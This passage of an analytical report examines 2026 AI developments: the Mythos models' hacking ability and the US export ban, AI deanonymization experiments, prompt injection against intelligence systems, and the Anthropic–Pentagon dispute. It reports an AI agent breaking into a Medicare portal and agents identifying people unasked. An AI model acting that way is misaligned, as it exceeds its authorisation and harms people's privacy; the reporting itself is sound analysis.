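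Defenders could use AI as well. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, written with the NCSC, lists three uses, which are making systems harder to attack, detecting and investigating threats, and automating the response. Glasswing provides figures for the first. Public evidence for the other two is thin, and includes an anecdote from Anthropic about a bank that used Mythos Preview to help stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million. Sperisen and colleagues note that tests of attack alone don't measure how much AI helps defenders, and they want exercises in which defenders can detect an attack and fight back. Such exercises are much more complex and expensive to build, and their results depend on how good the defenders are.

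Even if defenders win on average, the gains will be uneven. A browser maker can patch within days and update its users' software automatically. A hospital or water company may run software whose maker no longer exists, on machines it cannot easily switch off. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* focuses on organisations that are slow to adapt, many of which a state depends on. The same model could therefore make leading technology companies safer but hospitals and utilities more exposed until they catch up.

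## How did governments react to the cyber advances of 2026?

American agencies appear to have learned about Mythos Preview from its developer, Anthropic, which briefed officials on what the model could do around the time of its announcement on 7 April. Those officials included staff of the National Institute of Standards and Technology and of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency that helps protect American banks, power plants and other infrastructure from hackers. Within about a week, the White House had reportedly held calls with the heads of technology and security companies, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, was leading the response, according to Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos*.

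### Who got the model

The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects classified American networks, had access to Mythos Preview in April. Axios reported that it was one of about 40 organisations with access, of which Anthropic had named only 12. The NSA used the model even though the Pentagon, which oversees it, was in a contract dispute with Anthropic and had declared the company a risk to its supply chain. Axios could not establish how the agency was using it, though most organisations with access were searching their own networks for flaws. The NSA's British counterparts said they had access through AISI.

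Axios' *Scoop* on CISA reported later in the month that the agency had received a briefing but not the model. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the US AI Safety Institute, was reportedly testing it. It is unclear why CISA did not have the model. The agency had lost more than a third of its staff, the administration was proposing to cut its budget by up to $707 million, and its acting director told Congress that its resources were "more limited than I would like".

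If CISA had had access to the model, it could have tried it on the old, specialised software that water companies and hospitals run. Few of the security firms that look after such systems seem to have been among Anthropic's early partners either, so the organisations that find patching hardest had the least help preparing.

Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, was the leading political figure in the response. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) attributes this largely to the danger that attacks using Mythos would pose to the global financial system. In April, Bessent and the White House chief of staff met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to discuss the government's use of the model. US Cyber Command, the military's hacking arm, which shares its commander with the NSA, set up a task force.

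The NSA also wanted to use Mythos for more than checking its own defences. In early June the Financial Times reported that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency to adapt the model to its operations. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI reportedly breached ‘almost all’ NSA classified systems* relays the newspaper's sources as saying that the work could extend to breaking into networks in countries such as China and Iran. If so, the agency best placed to judge the danger of this capability was also preparing to use it.

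### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 eight weeks after the announcement of Mythos Preview. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), has a defensive part and a part about new models.

The defensive part of the order gave most agencies 30 days to act. The Pentagon and the committee responsible for national security systems had to prioritize defending their own networks. CISA had to issue directives for civilian agencies and make it easier for local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and utilities to get security tools, including advanced models where appropriate. The Treasury, with the NSA and CISA, had to set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws, check the findings and decide which patches should come first. The backlog from Anthropic's open-source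 scan had already shown the need for such a clearinghouse. But the order provided no new money for the work, and companies could choose whether to take part.

The order gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to develop a classified way of measuring new models' hacking ability and to set a threshold. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials, which models exceed the threshold and become "covered frontier models". Developers can ask the government whether a model they are building qualifies. If it does, they can let the government examine it for up to 30 days and then work with officials to choose which outside partners get early access.

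The text counts the 30 days back from a model's release to "other trusted partners", although several news reports described them as a period before public release. Release to partners can come much earlier. Anthropic's first partners received Mythos Preview nine weeks before the public got Fable 5, the general-use version of its successor. On that schedule, a government using the full 30 days would see a model about three months before the public did. According to Tom's Hardware, an earlier draft allowed 90 days, which would have given agencies longer to test a model but delayed defenders' access to it.

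The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, questioned Bessent about it the next day. Bessent denied that the administration had weakened earlier drafts and said the order "strikes a very good balance between innovation and safety" (FedScoop, *Treasury's Bessent backs Trump's AI order, voluntary cyber callout*, 2026).

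The threshold depends on cyber capability alone, so it would not cover a model that could plan a military campaign or speed up AI research but was poor at hacking. The US government therefore based its first formal alarm for frontier models on the capability its agencies already understood, and made a signals intelligence service responsible for triggering it.

### The ban on foreign users

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It had the same underlying abilities as Mythos 5, which only vetted partners could use, but had safeguards meant to block dangerous hacking requests. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a person close to Anthropic said that the company had told the government about the release several times and that nobody had objected.

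The objection came through Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. Its researchers had found what they considered a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards, and reported it to Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They sent him to Bessent, and he told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading model, not only Anthropic's. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

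On 12 June officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, but the company refused. At 5:21pm it received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring government approval before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. American export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the restriction covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10pm it had switched off both models for everybody.

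Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the letter did not explain the security concern. Anthropic believed that the alleged jailbreak amounted to asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix any flaws. The model had found a few minor flaws, all previously known, and Anthropic said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. The Decoder quotes Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, calling the order "an own goal against us". She agreed that the researchers had only asked what an ordinary defender would ask.

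Officials gave a different account. According to Fortune (2026), Trump adviser David Sacks said that the government had acted reluctantly after Amodei refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Another source told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" by treating the finding as an isolated one. An official also told Axios that no other company's model had reached Mythos's level. AISI's tests cast doubt on that claim, at least for the first version of Mythos Preview, because GPT-5.5 had matched its success rate on the simulated corporate network by May.

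The jailbreak was probably not the only cause. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA had been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The administration had approved access to Mythos for 111 organisations, many of them abroad, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of these, a South Korean telecommunications firm, of links to China. A source close to Anthropic says the company quickly cut off a global telecommunications firm once the government asked. Other reports identified the firm as SK Telecom, which denied any links to China. The NSA therefore seems to have been worried more by who was getting a capability it had known about since April than by a new test result.

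The ban also cut off allies. AISI had published some of the best evidence on what Mythos could do and had helped test Fable 5's safeguards. It still lost access to Mythos, according to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*. International Business Times' *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours* describes Washington's closest intelligence partners as caught off guard.

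The government reversed most of this within three weeks. On 26 June it let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised in return to give federal agencies future frontier models to test before release, and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Officials had reportedly first demanded safeguards that nobody could get round, which many specialists think no developer can yet provide. With a severity scale, officials can accept that some jailbreaks will succeed and judge each one by how much harm it allows.

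The US government also asked OpenAI to restrict its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). The executive order had disclaimed any power to license models, but ten days after signing it, the administration used export law to much the same effect. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Fortune that the legal basis was very shaky because the export rules were not written for a service that the public uses over the internet.

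### Did Mythos break into classified systems within hours?

On 11 June, the day of Jassy's call, Warner made the most alarming public claim about the model, telling a Senate hearing that it had needed only hours to break into "almost all" of the country's classified systems. He said he had this from General Joshua Rudd, the head of both the NSA and Cyber Command. The Economist repeated the remark a few days later, and social media users turned it into news that an AI had hacked the NSA.

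Nobody at the hearing could confirm the claim. The official notice, the Senate Banking Committee's *AI and the American Dream* (2026), lists four witnesses from a trade association, two think tanks and a research institute, and none from the government. Warner was arguing for compulsory tests of new models, which gave him a reason to choose a striking example. But he also sits on the committee that oversees the NSA, so he had a plausible way of knowing.

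SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says* reports that an American official, speaking anonymously, later confirmed part of the story to the Associated Press. The official said that Anthropic and American intelligence agencies had tested Mythos together under Project Glasswing, and that the model had identified certain flaws in highly sensitive systems within hours. The official added that this did not mean the model could exploit the flaws in that time. Warner had made the much stronger claim that the model broke into the systems. The NSA declined to comment.

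Shashank Joshi, who wrote the Economist article, said that it "would be a mistake to read that literally" and that he should have added caveats. He thought the result must have depended on using Mythos with other tools under very particular conditions. The exercise was a red-team test, in which an organisation attacks its own systems to find their weaknesses. Such tests often start from inside the network, and classified networks rely heavily on being cut off from the internet for their security. Where the NSA's testers started has not been made public, but if they started inside, they skipped breaking in, which would be the hardest step for a foreign attacker.

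The claim is also hard to interpret because neither Warner nor the official said how many systems the testers tried, what counted as breaking in, or how long a human team would have needed. In *Mythos Finds Security Flaws on Govt Systems, Experts Warn Against Hype* (2026), specialists consulted by the advisory firm IANS saw the episode mainly as a sign that AI can speed up the search for flaws in old and custom-built systems, which are hard to modernise and common in government networks.

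Some readers thought the test prompted the ban. Tom's Hardware dates the test to 11 June, the day before Lutnick's letter, but that was the date of Warner's remark. Neither Warner nor the official gave a date for the test, and the NSA had been using Mythos since April. The evidence supports a narrower claim than Warner's: the NSA tested the model against sensitive American systems and found flaws quickly enough to impress the general in charge. This still helps answer whether agencies notice such advances, because the NSA was judging the model on real networks that no outside tester could reach.

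### "Not years, it is months"

On 22 June the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint warning to business leaders titled *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026). Its signatories included the head of the NSA's cyber security directorate, the chief executive of Britain's NCSC and the acting director of CISA. Ten days earlier, the US government had cut the other four countries off from Anthropic's best models.

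The agencies wrote that they expected frontier models to exceed what industry anticipated and to transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they added, without saying exactly what would happen by then. CyberScoop took this to mean that abilities like those of the restricted models would become widely available to the public within the year. That reading is reasonable because the restricted models already existed, but the agencies' sentence is about models improving rather than public access to them. The agencies did not name a model, cite a test or describe an attack, so an outsider cannot tell whether they were relying on intelligence or on the results AISI had already published.

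The agencies advised companies to disconnect systems that do not need to be online, install patches faster, replace software its maker no longer supports, limit who can log in to important systems, and practise responding to a break-in. They wrote that these steps "are not new, but are now urgent", and warned that AI shortens the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in an attack. They also recommended that defenders use AI themselves.

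This could mean that the threat was less novel than the warning's tone suggested. More than 100 security specialists and executives argued this in a letter asking the administration to lift its ban. They called the Mythos models "quite good" at finding flaws and turning them into attacks, but "not uniquely good", and many said they regularly did such work with other models, including open-weight ones. Danny Jenkins, chief executive of the security company ThreatLocker, said he had used a weaker Claude model to take over a machine with ransomware. He thinks AI speeds up the discovery of flaws that somebody would have found eventually, and that governments should concentrate on making systems harder to attack. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* criticizes "an edge of panic" in the debate and doubts that ever-tighter restrictions on access are the right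 lesson.

The letter's signatories had an interest in getting their tools back, but AISI's results support them on one point. Mythos Preview had a clear lead over other models for only a few weeks. But if several models have these abilities, the danger is more widespread, and banning one model does little to reduce it. The threat can also be new even if the advice is old. An organisation that takes two months to install a patch may have been reasonably safe when few people could write a working attack and a skilled person needed three weeks to do it, but it is much less safe when a model can write one in hours. The agencies' main difficulty was that the advice had not worked before. Many of the organisations that most needed it had kept old systems for years because replacing them was expensive, and the statement offered no help with the cost.

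### China and other governments

Other governments first asked for access to Mythos. Herrera and Nolan describe foreign governments and businesses as clamouring for the model to secure their own code. The June ban then showed them that Washington could withdraw such access overnight. At the G7 summit in France the following week, with Presidents Trump and Macron in the room, Amodei urged leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter" over AI rules.

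China's best-documented reaction came from its intelligence chief, Chen Yixin, who heads the Ministry of State Security. He described six major risks from AI in the journal of the country's internet regulator. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that he named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. He predicted that flaws would be found on an industrial scale and that there would be contests of "AI versus AI". He did not accuse anyone of using either model against China.

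Anthropic was already blocking users in countries that Washington regards as adversaries, so Chen's ministry was unlikely to have official access to Mythos. It could still have learned most of what he wrote from the company's announcements and AISI's reports. When a developer publicises a dangerous capability to warn defenders, rival intelligence services learn of it too. Martin reported the article in mid-September, five months after the announcement of Mythos Preview, but that date is weak evidence of when the ministry first took notice, since an intelligence service has no reason to publish its concerns promptly. The first risk Chen listed was the use of AI to spread rumours and hostile opinions that might threaten Communist Party rule, rather than hacking.

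In September, the NSA, CISA and the FBI warned that Chinese companies were systematically copying capabilities from American frontier models through "distillation", according to Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*. Distillation means training one model on large numbers of another model's answers. Restricting a powerful model to trusted partners works less well if a rival can reproduce some of its abilities from the public version's answers.

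### What raised the alarm

Governments learned of the cyber advances of 2026 mainly from developers' disclosures. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, briefed the agencies and chose who would get it. Even the complaint that led to the ban came from another technology company, and it reached the White House partly because Jassy already had a call scheduled.

Government tests let officials check Anthropic's claims, and a finding in the NSA's own networks probably persuaded generals and senators more than any company statement could. Other governments could also cite AISI's results. But both AISI and the NSA needed the developer's cooperation to run their tests, so a company could have avoided them by keeping quiet about a model.

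No security agency is publicly known to have discovered an advance in AI hacking through its own monitoring in these months, though agencies rarely publish such discoveries and one may have happened in secret. The Medicare case in Australia still suggests that their monitoring has gaps. In June 2026 an AI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Australia's cyber security agency signed the Five Eyes warning that same month. The developer discovered the intrusion in August, and the Australian government learned of it on 10 September, at least ten weeks after it happened.

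The developer in that case first had to find the access in its own records, and then at least ten days passed before the government knew. Agencies in other countries would face the same delays. Executive Order 14409 gives American officials a voluntary way to examine a powerful model before release, but it does not require a developer to tell them when one of its agents has broken into somebody's system.

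## Would AI that reads everything an intelligence service collects be noticed?

Outsiders are much less likely to notice an advance in intelligence analysis than an advance in hacking. A cyber attack leaves traces on somebody else's machines, whereas an AI system that reads intercepted messages works inside the agency that collected them. The people who wrote the messages have no way of knowing that anyone, human or machine, has read them.

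### From collection to report

An intelligence service collects phone calls, messages, photographs, agents' reports and data that companies sell. Before a minister reads about any of it, staff transcribe the speech and translate it, often from a dialect full of nicknames and code words. They then sort the material and discard most of it. An analyst links what remains, working out, for instance, that two phones belong to one man and that his cousin paid for the van he hired. The analyst then writes a report on what the evidence means and how far to trust it.

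All of this takes more human time than services have ever had. Suppose a service intercepts a million three-minute calls a day, or 50,000 hours of speech. If a linguist can listen attentively for six hours a day, the service needs more than 8,000 linguists to hear everything once. The NSA wrote in a public paper in August 2013 that it selected for review only 0.025% of the internet data it touched. Even important intercepts can wait too long for a translator. The congressional inquiry into the attacks of 11 September 2001 found that the NSA had intercepted messages hinting at terrorist activity in the preceding days, but that nobody translated them until afterwards. The messages gave no place or target, so a prompt translation might not have helped.

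Agencies have mainly searched what they collect for phone numbers, addresses and keywords connected with people they already suspect. This finds a suspect's contacts but tends to miss people nobody suspects yet. In *Autonomous Systems in the Intelligence Community*, an article in the CIA's journal, Holzer and Moses (2015) noted that the software of the time left analysts to find the relevant data themselves. They hoped for a system that would select, collect and lay out the data relevant to a decision, but thought it would take much more research.

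The milestone is a system that reads everything an intelligence service collects and analyses it as well as an expert would. Both abilities are necessary, because a system that understood little of what it read would only produce large numbers of summaries, and a slow reader, however good its analysis, would add only about as much as one more analyst.

### The false-alarm problem

Reading everything can produce far more false alarms than real leads, because almost everybody is innocent. In a country of 100 million people where 100 are planning attacks, a filter that flags 99% of the plotters and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag 99 plotters and 999,999 innocent people. Only about one flagged person in 10,000 would be a plotter.

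Let *π* be the fraction of the population who are targets, *s* the fraction of targets that the filter flags, and *f* the fraction of other people that it wrongly flags. The filter's *precision*, the share of flagged people who really are targets, is then:

precision = *πs* / (*πs* + (1 − *π*)*f*)

When *π* is one in a million, precision depends mostly on *f*. Catching all 100 plotters instead of 99 would add one correct name to the list, but cutting *f* from 1% to 0.1% would remove about 900,000 innocent people.

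At 15 minutes per file, checking the flagged files would occupy about 140 analysts for a year. An agency without those analysts would have little use for the filter. A language model can read every flagged file in their place. Suppose it keeps the flag on 95% of the plotters and on one in 1,000 of the innocent people.

| Stage | Plotters on the list | Innocent people on the list | Share who are plotters |
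|---|---|---|---|
| Whole population | 100 | 99,999,900 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| After the filter | 99 | 999,999 | About 1 in 10,000 |
| After a model reads each flagged file | 94 | 1,000 | About 1 in 12 |

Two analysts could check the final list in under a month. But the system has missed six plotters, and an agency that arrested everyone on the list without checking them first would detain more than ten innocent people for each plotter.

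The result also depends on the model not repeating the filter's mistakes. The filter may have flagged a crime novelist or a reporter who covers extremism for writing that would also mislead the model. If the model wrongly kept one in 100 of the innocent people instead of one in 1,000, analysts would face about 10,000 files. A real agency would struggle to measure its error rates, since it may not learn of a plotter it missed until he acts.

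### Experiments on identifying people

Researchers have measured how often AI makes mistakes in one part of an analyst's work, identifying the person behind an anonymous account or set of records. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers removed names, links and other direct identifiers from a summary of each user's posts, then gave the summary to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent correctly named 226 people (67%), named the wrong person 25 times and mostly declined to answer in the other cases. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, so a service could investigate the million flagged people in the example for $1 million to $4 million.

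A second experiment tested a method that could work on a large population. A model condensed each person's writing into a profile, and a fast mathematical comparison picked the 100 most similar candidates. Other models then read those candidates' profiles, chose a match or declined to, and rated their confidence. The system had to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the same people's accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. With the confidence threshold set so that 99% of its answers were right, it found 45.1% of the people. The fast comparison alone found 4.4%, and an older statistical method found 0.1%. Most of the gain at that threshold therefore came from having models read the shortlist, a step similar to the second stage in the false-alarm example.

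The task became harder only slowly as the number of candidates grew. At 90% precision, the system found 68% of people among 1,000 candidates and 55% among 89,000. Lermen and colleagues extended the trend to 100 million candidates and estimated 27%, but this is a very rough guess because 100 million is more than a thousand times the largest group they tested.

They also examined what happens when few of the people being searched for are in the database, which is closer to a hunt for rare targets. Using Reddit accounts, they calculated that their method could still find at least 9% of the people who were in the database, at 90% precision, even if only one search in 10,000 had a correct answer. These figures allow only about one false identification per million people who have no match, but the researchers had tested only 5,000 such people. Even if the method made no mistakes on those 5,000,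 its true error rate could be as high as about one in 1,700, and precision would then fall to roughly 1.5%. The experiment therefore does not establish that the method would work for finding 100 plotters among 100 million people.

*From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could link scattered records that identify nobody on their own. An agent received a few of one person's film ratings, with the dates and scores slightly altered, and had to find that person among 1,000 anonymous Netflix histories. With only two ratings, GPT-5 succeeded 79.2% of the time. A method that experts had designed for this task succeeded 56.0% of the time, or 60.2% with a setting that better matched the altered dates. The result depended heavily on the model, since Claude 4.5 succeeded 53.3% of the time. With four or more ratings, both models succeeded more than 90%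 of the time.

In a harder test, an agent with web access read 40 anonymous search histories that AOL had released in 2006. It named 10 people whose identities the researchers confirmed from public evidence. The researchers had chosen histories that kept mentioning the same places, jobs or interests, so the one-in-four rate doesn't apply to ordinary users. Agents also identified people without being asked to. When given ordinary analysis tasks in an artificial test with known answers, Claude 4.5 linked the records to the right person in 16 of 20 cases.

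More recent models can sometimes recognise an author from a single text without searching. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 about 15,000 anonymous reviews of papers submitted to a machine-learning conference in 2020. The conference had never published the reviews, yet the model named the right author for 55% of them. It also gave the right username for 69% of comments by very active Reddit users. Its accuracy depended on how much of an author's writing had been in its training data, so the method threatens a dissident who has published for years much more than a courier who has never posted anything.

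These experiments support the coverage half of the milestone better than the quality half. They show that models can cheaply do linking work that used to take a skilled investigator hours. None of them tests whether a model can do a senior analyst's job of judging what a foreign government intends to do.

### Bad data, invented findings and deception

The experiments mostly used fluent public writing by people who were not hiding from a government. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that users who link their accounts to their real names are probably easier to identify than most. Intercepts are messier, and a service may have half of a conversation, a poor transcript or calls from a phone that a whole family shares. If the file attributes the phone to the wrong brother, a system that reads everything may collect a lot of accurate information about the wrong man. Human analysts make this mistake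 too, but a shared system can repeat it in thousands of files before anybody notices.

Models also invent findings. In the Hacker News experiment, one in ten of the names the agent gave was wrong. An agency can require a system to cite an intercept for every claim and have a person or a second model check each citation. This catches invented quotations and some bad inferences, but it can't reveal an important message the system left out. To test for omissions, the agency would have to hide known cases in the data and see whether the system finds them.

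Deliberate deception is the most serious objection, because the targets who matter most will try hardest to deceive. Holzer and Moses warned in 2015 that adversaries could fool sensors with different paint or materials, and could plant false code in the centres that process intelligence. People can also disguise their writing. *I Am No One* (2026) describes a method in which a model analyses sentence length, vocabulary, tone and punctuation in five samples of an author's work, and software then rewrites new texts to hide that style. But Lermen and colleagues' system relied mainly on what people said, so changing their style would not protect people who keep mentioning the same job and town.

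A target who knows that an AI is reading his messages can also write messages to manipulate it. He can hide instructions to the model in an ordinary message (prompt injection) or use AI to generate thousands of messages about plots that do not exist. If his side has a similar model, he can test the messages on it first. The fake plots increase *f*, the error rate that most affects whether the filter is useful.

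These objections make it doubtful that such a system would perform as well as experts against a trained foreign intelligence officer. They apply much less to ordinary people, who take no precautions and whose data is plentiful. The system is therefore likely to work on a state's own population before it works on a rival's spies.

### What states are known to do

The best official evidence of American use comes from a lawsuit. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. By January 2026 the usage policy for the Pentagon's work allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. The order does not describe how well Claude performed these tasks, but Pete Hegseth, the defence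 secretary, told the company in February that the model had "exquisite capabilities".

Some of the evidence about China comes from OpenAI, which can see what people ask its models. In February 2025 the company reported banning accounts, apparently based in China, whose users had sought help with code and sales material for a surveillance tool. The users said the tool searched Western social media for calls to protest about human rights in China and reported them to the Chinese authorities. In October 2025 OpenAI described another user, probably connected to a Chinese government body, who wanted help with a proposal for a system to compare travel bookings with police records and warn of Uyghurs' movements. Because these users wanted help to describe or build systems, the reports are better evidence of what officials want than of whether the systems work.

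The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported in March 2025 that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence service, had trained a language model on intercepted Palestinian calls and messages. The unit wanted a system that understood spoken Arabic and could answer questions about the people the unit was watching. The model was still in training in the second half of 2024, and the reporters could not establish whether the unit had put it to use. In September 2025, Microsoft withdrew some services from the unit after The Guardian reported that the unit kept a vast archive of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's servers.

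### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept a contract allowing "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

Anthropic argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. A report to the Director of National Intelligence, declassified in 2023, confirmed that American agencies already buy large amounts of commercial data about Americans. These purchases threaten privacy less when nobody has time to read most of the data. If a model can read all of it and assemble a file on every citizen, restricting agencies to "lawful" surveillance protects privacy much less than it did when Congress wrote the rules. Anthropic also said that Claude might collect more information about Americans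 than its user intended.

The Pentagon argued that elected leaders and the law should decide how the armed forces use a tool, and that a supplier should not have a veto. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had told him that officials would have to call the company in real time for an exception to its limits. In a memorandum of 2 March 2026, he warned that the company might disable or alter the model during a military operation. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues more mildly that a company may refuse the government's business, but a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty in operations.

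Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree. The company refused, and that afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced that he would label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation Congress created to protect military systems from sabotage by adversaries, and he barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. But on 4 March Michael wrote to Anthropic that the two sides were "very close", and Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* reported in April that some officials wanted the fight to end so they could use the company's tools.

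Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes, and the courts have disagreed. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She held that the Pentagon could choose another supplier but had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it. She also found that Anthropic could not access, change or shut down Claude once the Pentagon had installed it, and that the Pentagon tested each new model before use.

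On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other statute. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the question depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks that the department considered necessary and permitted by contract. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her as writing that the law does not cover "a contractor’s honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

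The two courts' findings about the technology can both be true. Anthropic cannot access a model that the Pentagon has already installed, but it decides during training what the next model will refuse to do. The courts disagree mainly about whether such openly declared refusals can count as a supply-chain risk.

The appeals ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department. It does not exclude Anthropic from the rest of the government, and Lin's judgment remains in force. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*), arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona (2026), *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).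 The administration opposed a rehearing on 18 November, saying the case raises no legal question of wide importance (Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the request was still pending, and Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case.

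### Who would notice

The agency that owns such a system would notice the improvement almost at once and know that AI was responsible. Its backlog of untranslated calls would shrink, and it could test the system on closed cases to see whether it found the culprit sooner than the analysts had. But if the system improved through a series of gradual upgrades, as with Maven, the agency might not notice when it passed the milestone. Staff would also have little reason to warn anyone about a tool that made their work easier.

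The developer might know less than its customer about how a model is used. Anthropic has no direct view of how the Pentagon uses Claude and cannot read the department's prompts, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. It therefore had no technical means of enforcing its contractual ban on mass surveillance. In the cyber cases of 2025 and 2026, by contrast, developers could often see from their own records what their models had done. Citizens have even less information. They learned about the Israeli model from journalists' sources, and about some of the permitted American uses from court papers produced by a dispute between a supplier and its customer.

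A rival service would see only the consequences. More of its agents might be arrested, or foreign negotiators might seem to know its government's positions in advance, but a traitor or a broken code would explain these losses just as well. During the Second World War, German naval investigators repeatedly concluded that their Enigma cipher was secure and looked for other explanations, such as spies and radar, while the Allies were reading their signals. The consequences would be more serious if a state used similar AI on satellite images and sonar recordings to track submarines and missile launchers, but they might be no easier to explain.

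However, a rival can learn what such AI can do without seeing another state's system. It can read the published experiments, or run an open-weight model on its own intercepts and measure the result. A competent service should therefore recognise the general capability early, even if it can't tell which opponents are using it or on how much data.

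## Can AI plan military operations, and who would notice?

Every defence ministry employs planning officers, who use intelligence about what an enemy is doing to work out how to respond. By late 2026 American forces were using AI in several parts of this process, most heavily in targeting, and had tested it against human planners on small problems. Nobody has publicly shown an AI system that can plan a whole campaign.

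### How a staff makes a plan

Suppose a government orders its armed forces to reopen a strait that an enemy has mined. The staff starts with *mission analysis*. It works out what the order requires, which forces are available, what limits the government has set and what the enemy will probably do. It also lists what it doesn't know and asks intelligence officers to find out.

The planners then write several *courses of action*, which are detailed options for carrying out the mission. One option might be to clear the mines under air cover, and another to land troops first to destroy the missile batteries on the shore. Each must specify who moves where, in what order and with what support. Officers then war-game each option, talking through it move by move while colleagues play the enemy. They may discover that the minesweepers would arrive two days before the aircraft meant to protect them.

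The staff compares the options, the commander picks one, and the staff turns it into orders, with annexes on fuel, ammunition, communications and medical care. Targeting happens at the same time. Officers identify things worth attacking, check the legal position and the risk to civilians, match a weapon to each target and assess the damage afterwards. A brigade may finish the whole process in a day, but planning a major war can take many months.

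Computers have helped with parts of military planning for decades. Before the 1991 Gulf War, American planners used an AI scheduling program called DART to work out how to move troops and equipment to the region.

### Maven and the Iran war

Pigman's *AI at war* (2026) describes Project Maven as starting out as a narrow experiment to help analysts get through drone video. It grew into the Maven Smart System, which now serves every American regional command. The Washington think tank CSIS explains how the system works in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* In 2024, Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed the system data from 179 sources. Image-recognition models mark possible targets on a shared map. A user selects one, compares the aircraft and missiles that could reach it by time, distance and fuel, sends the order and watches the result. Officers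 used to transfer this information by hand between eight or nine separate systems.

Nobody outside the Pentagon seems to know how many people use Maven. Tom's Hardware gives a figure of more than 20,000. CSIS estimates roughly 80,000, which it extrapolated from a report of 20,000 users in May 2025 and a claim by Palantir, the company that builds the system, that the number doubles every six months.

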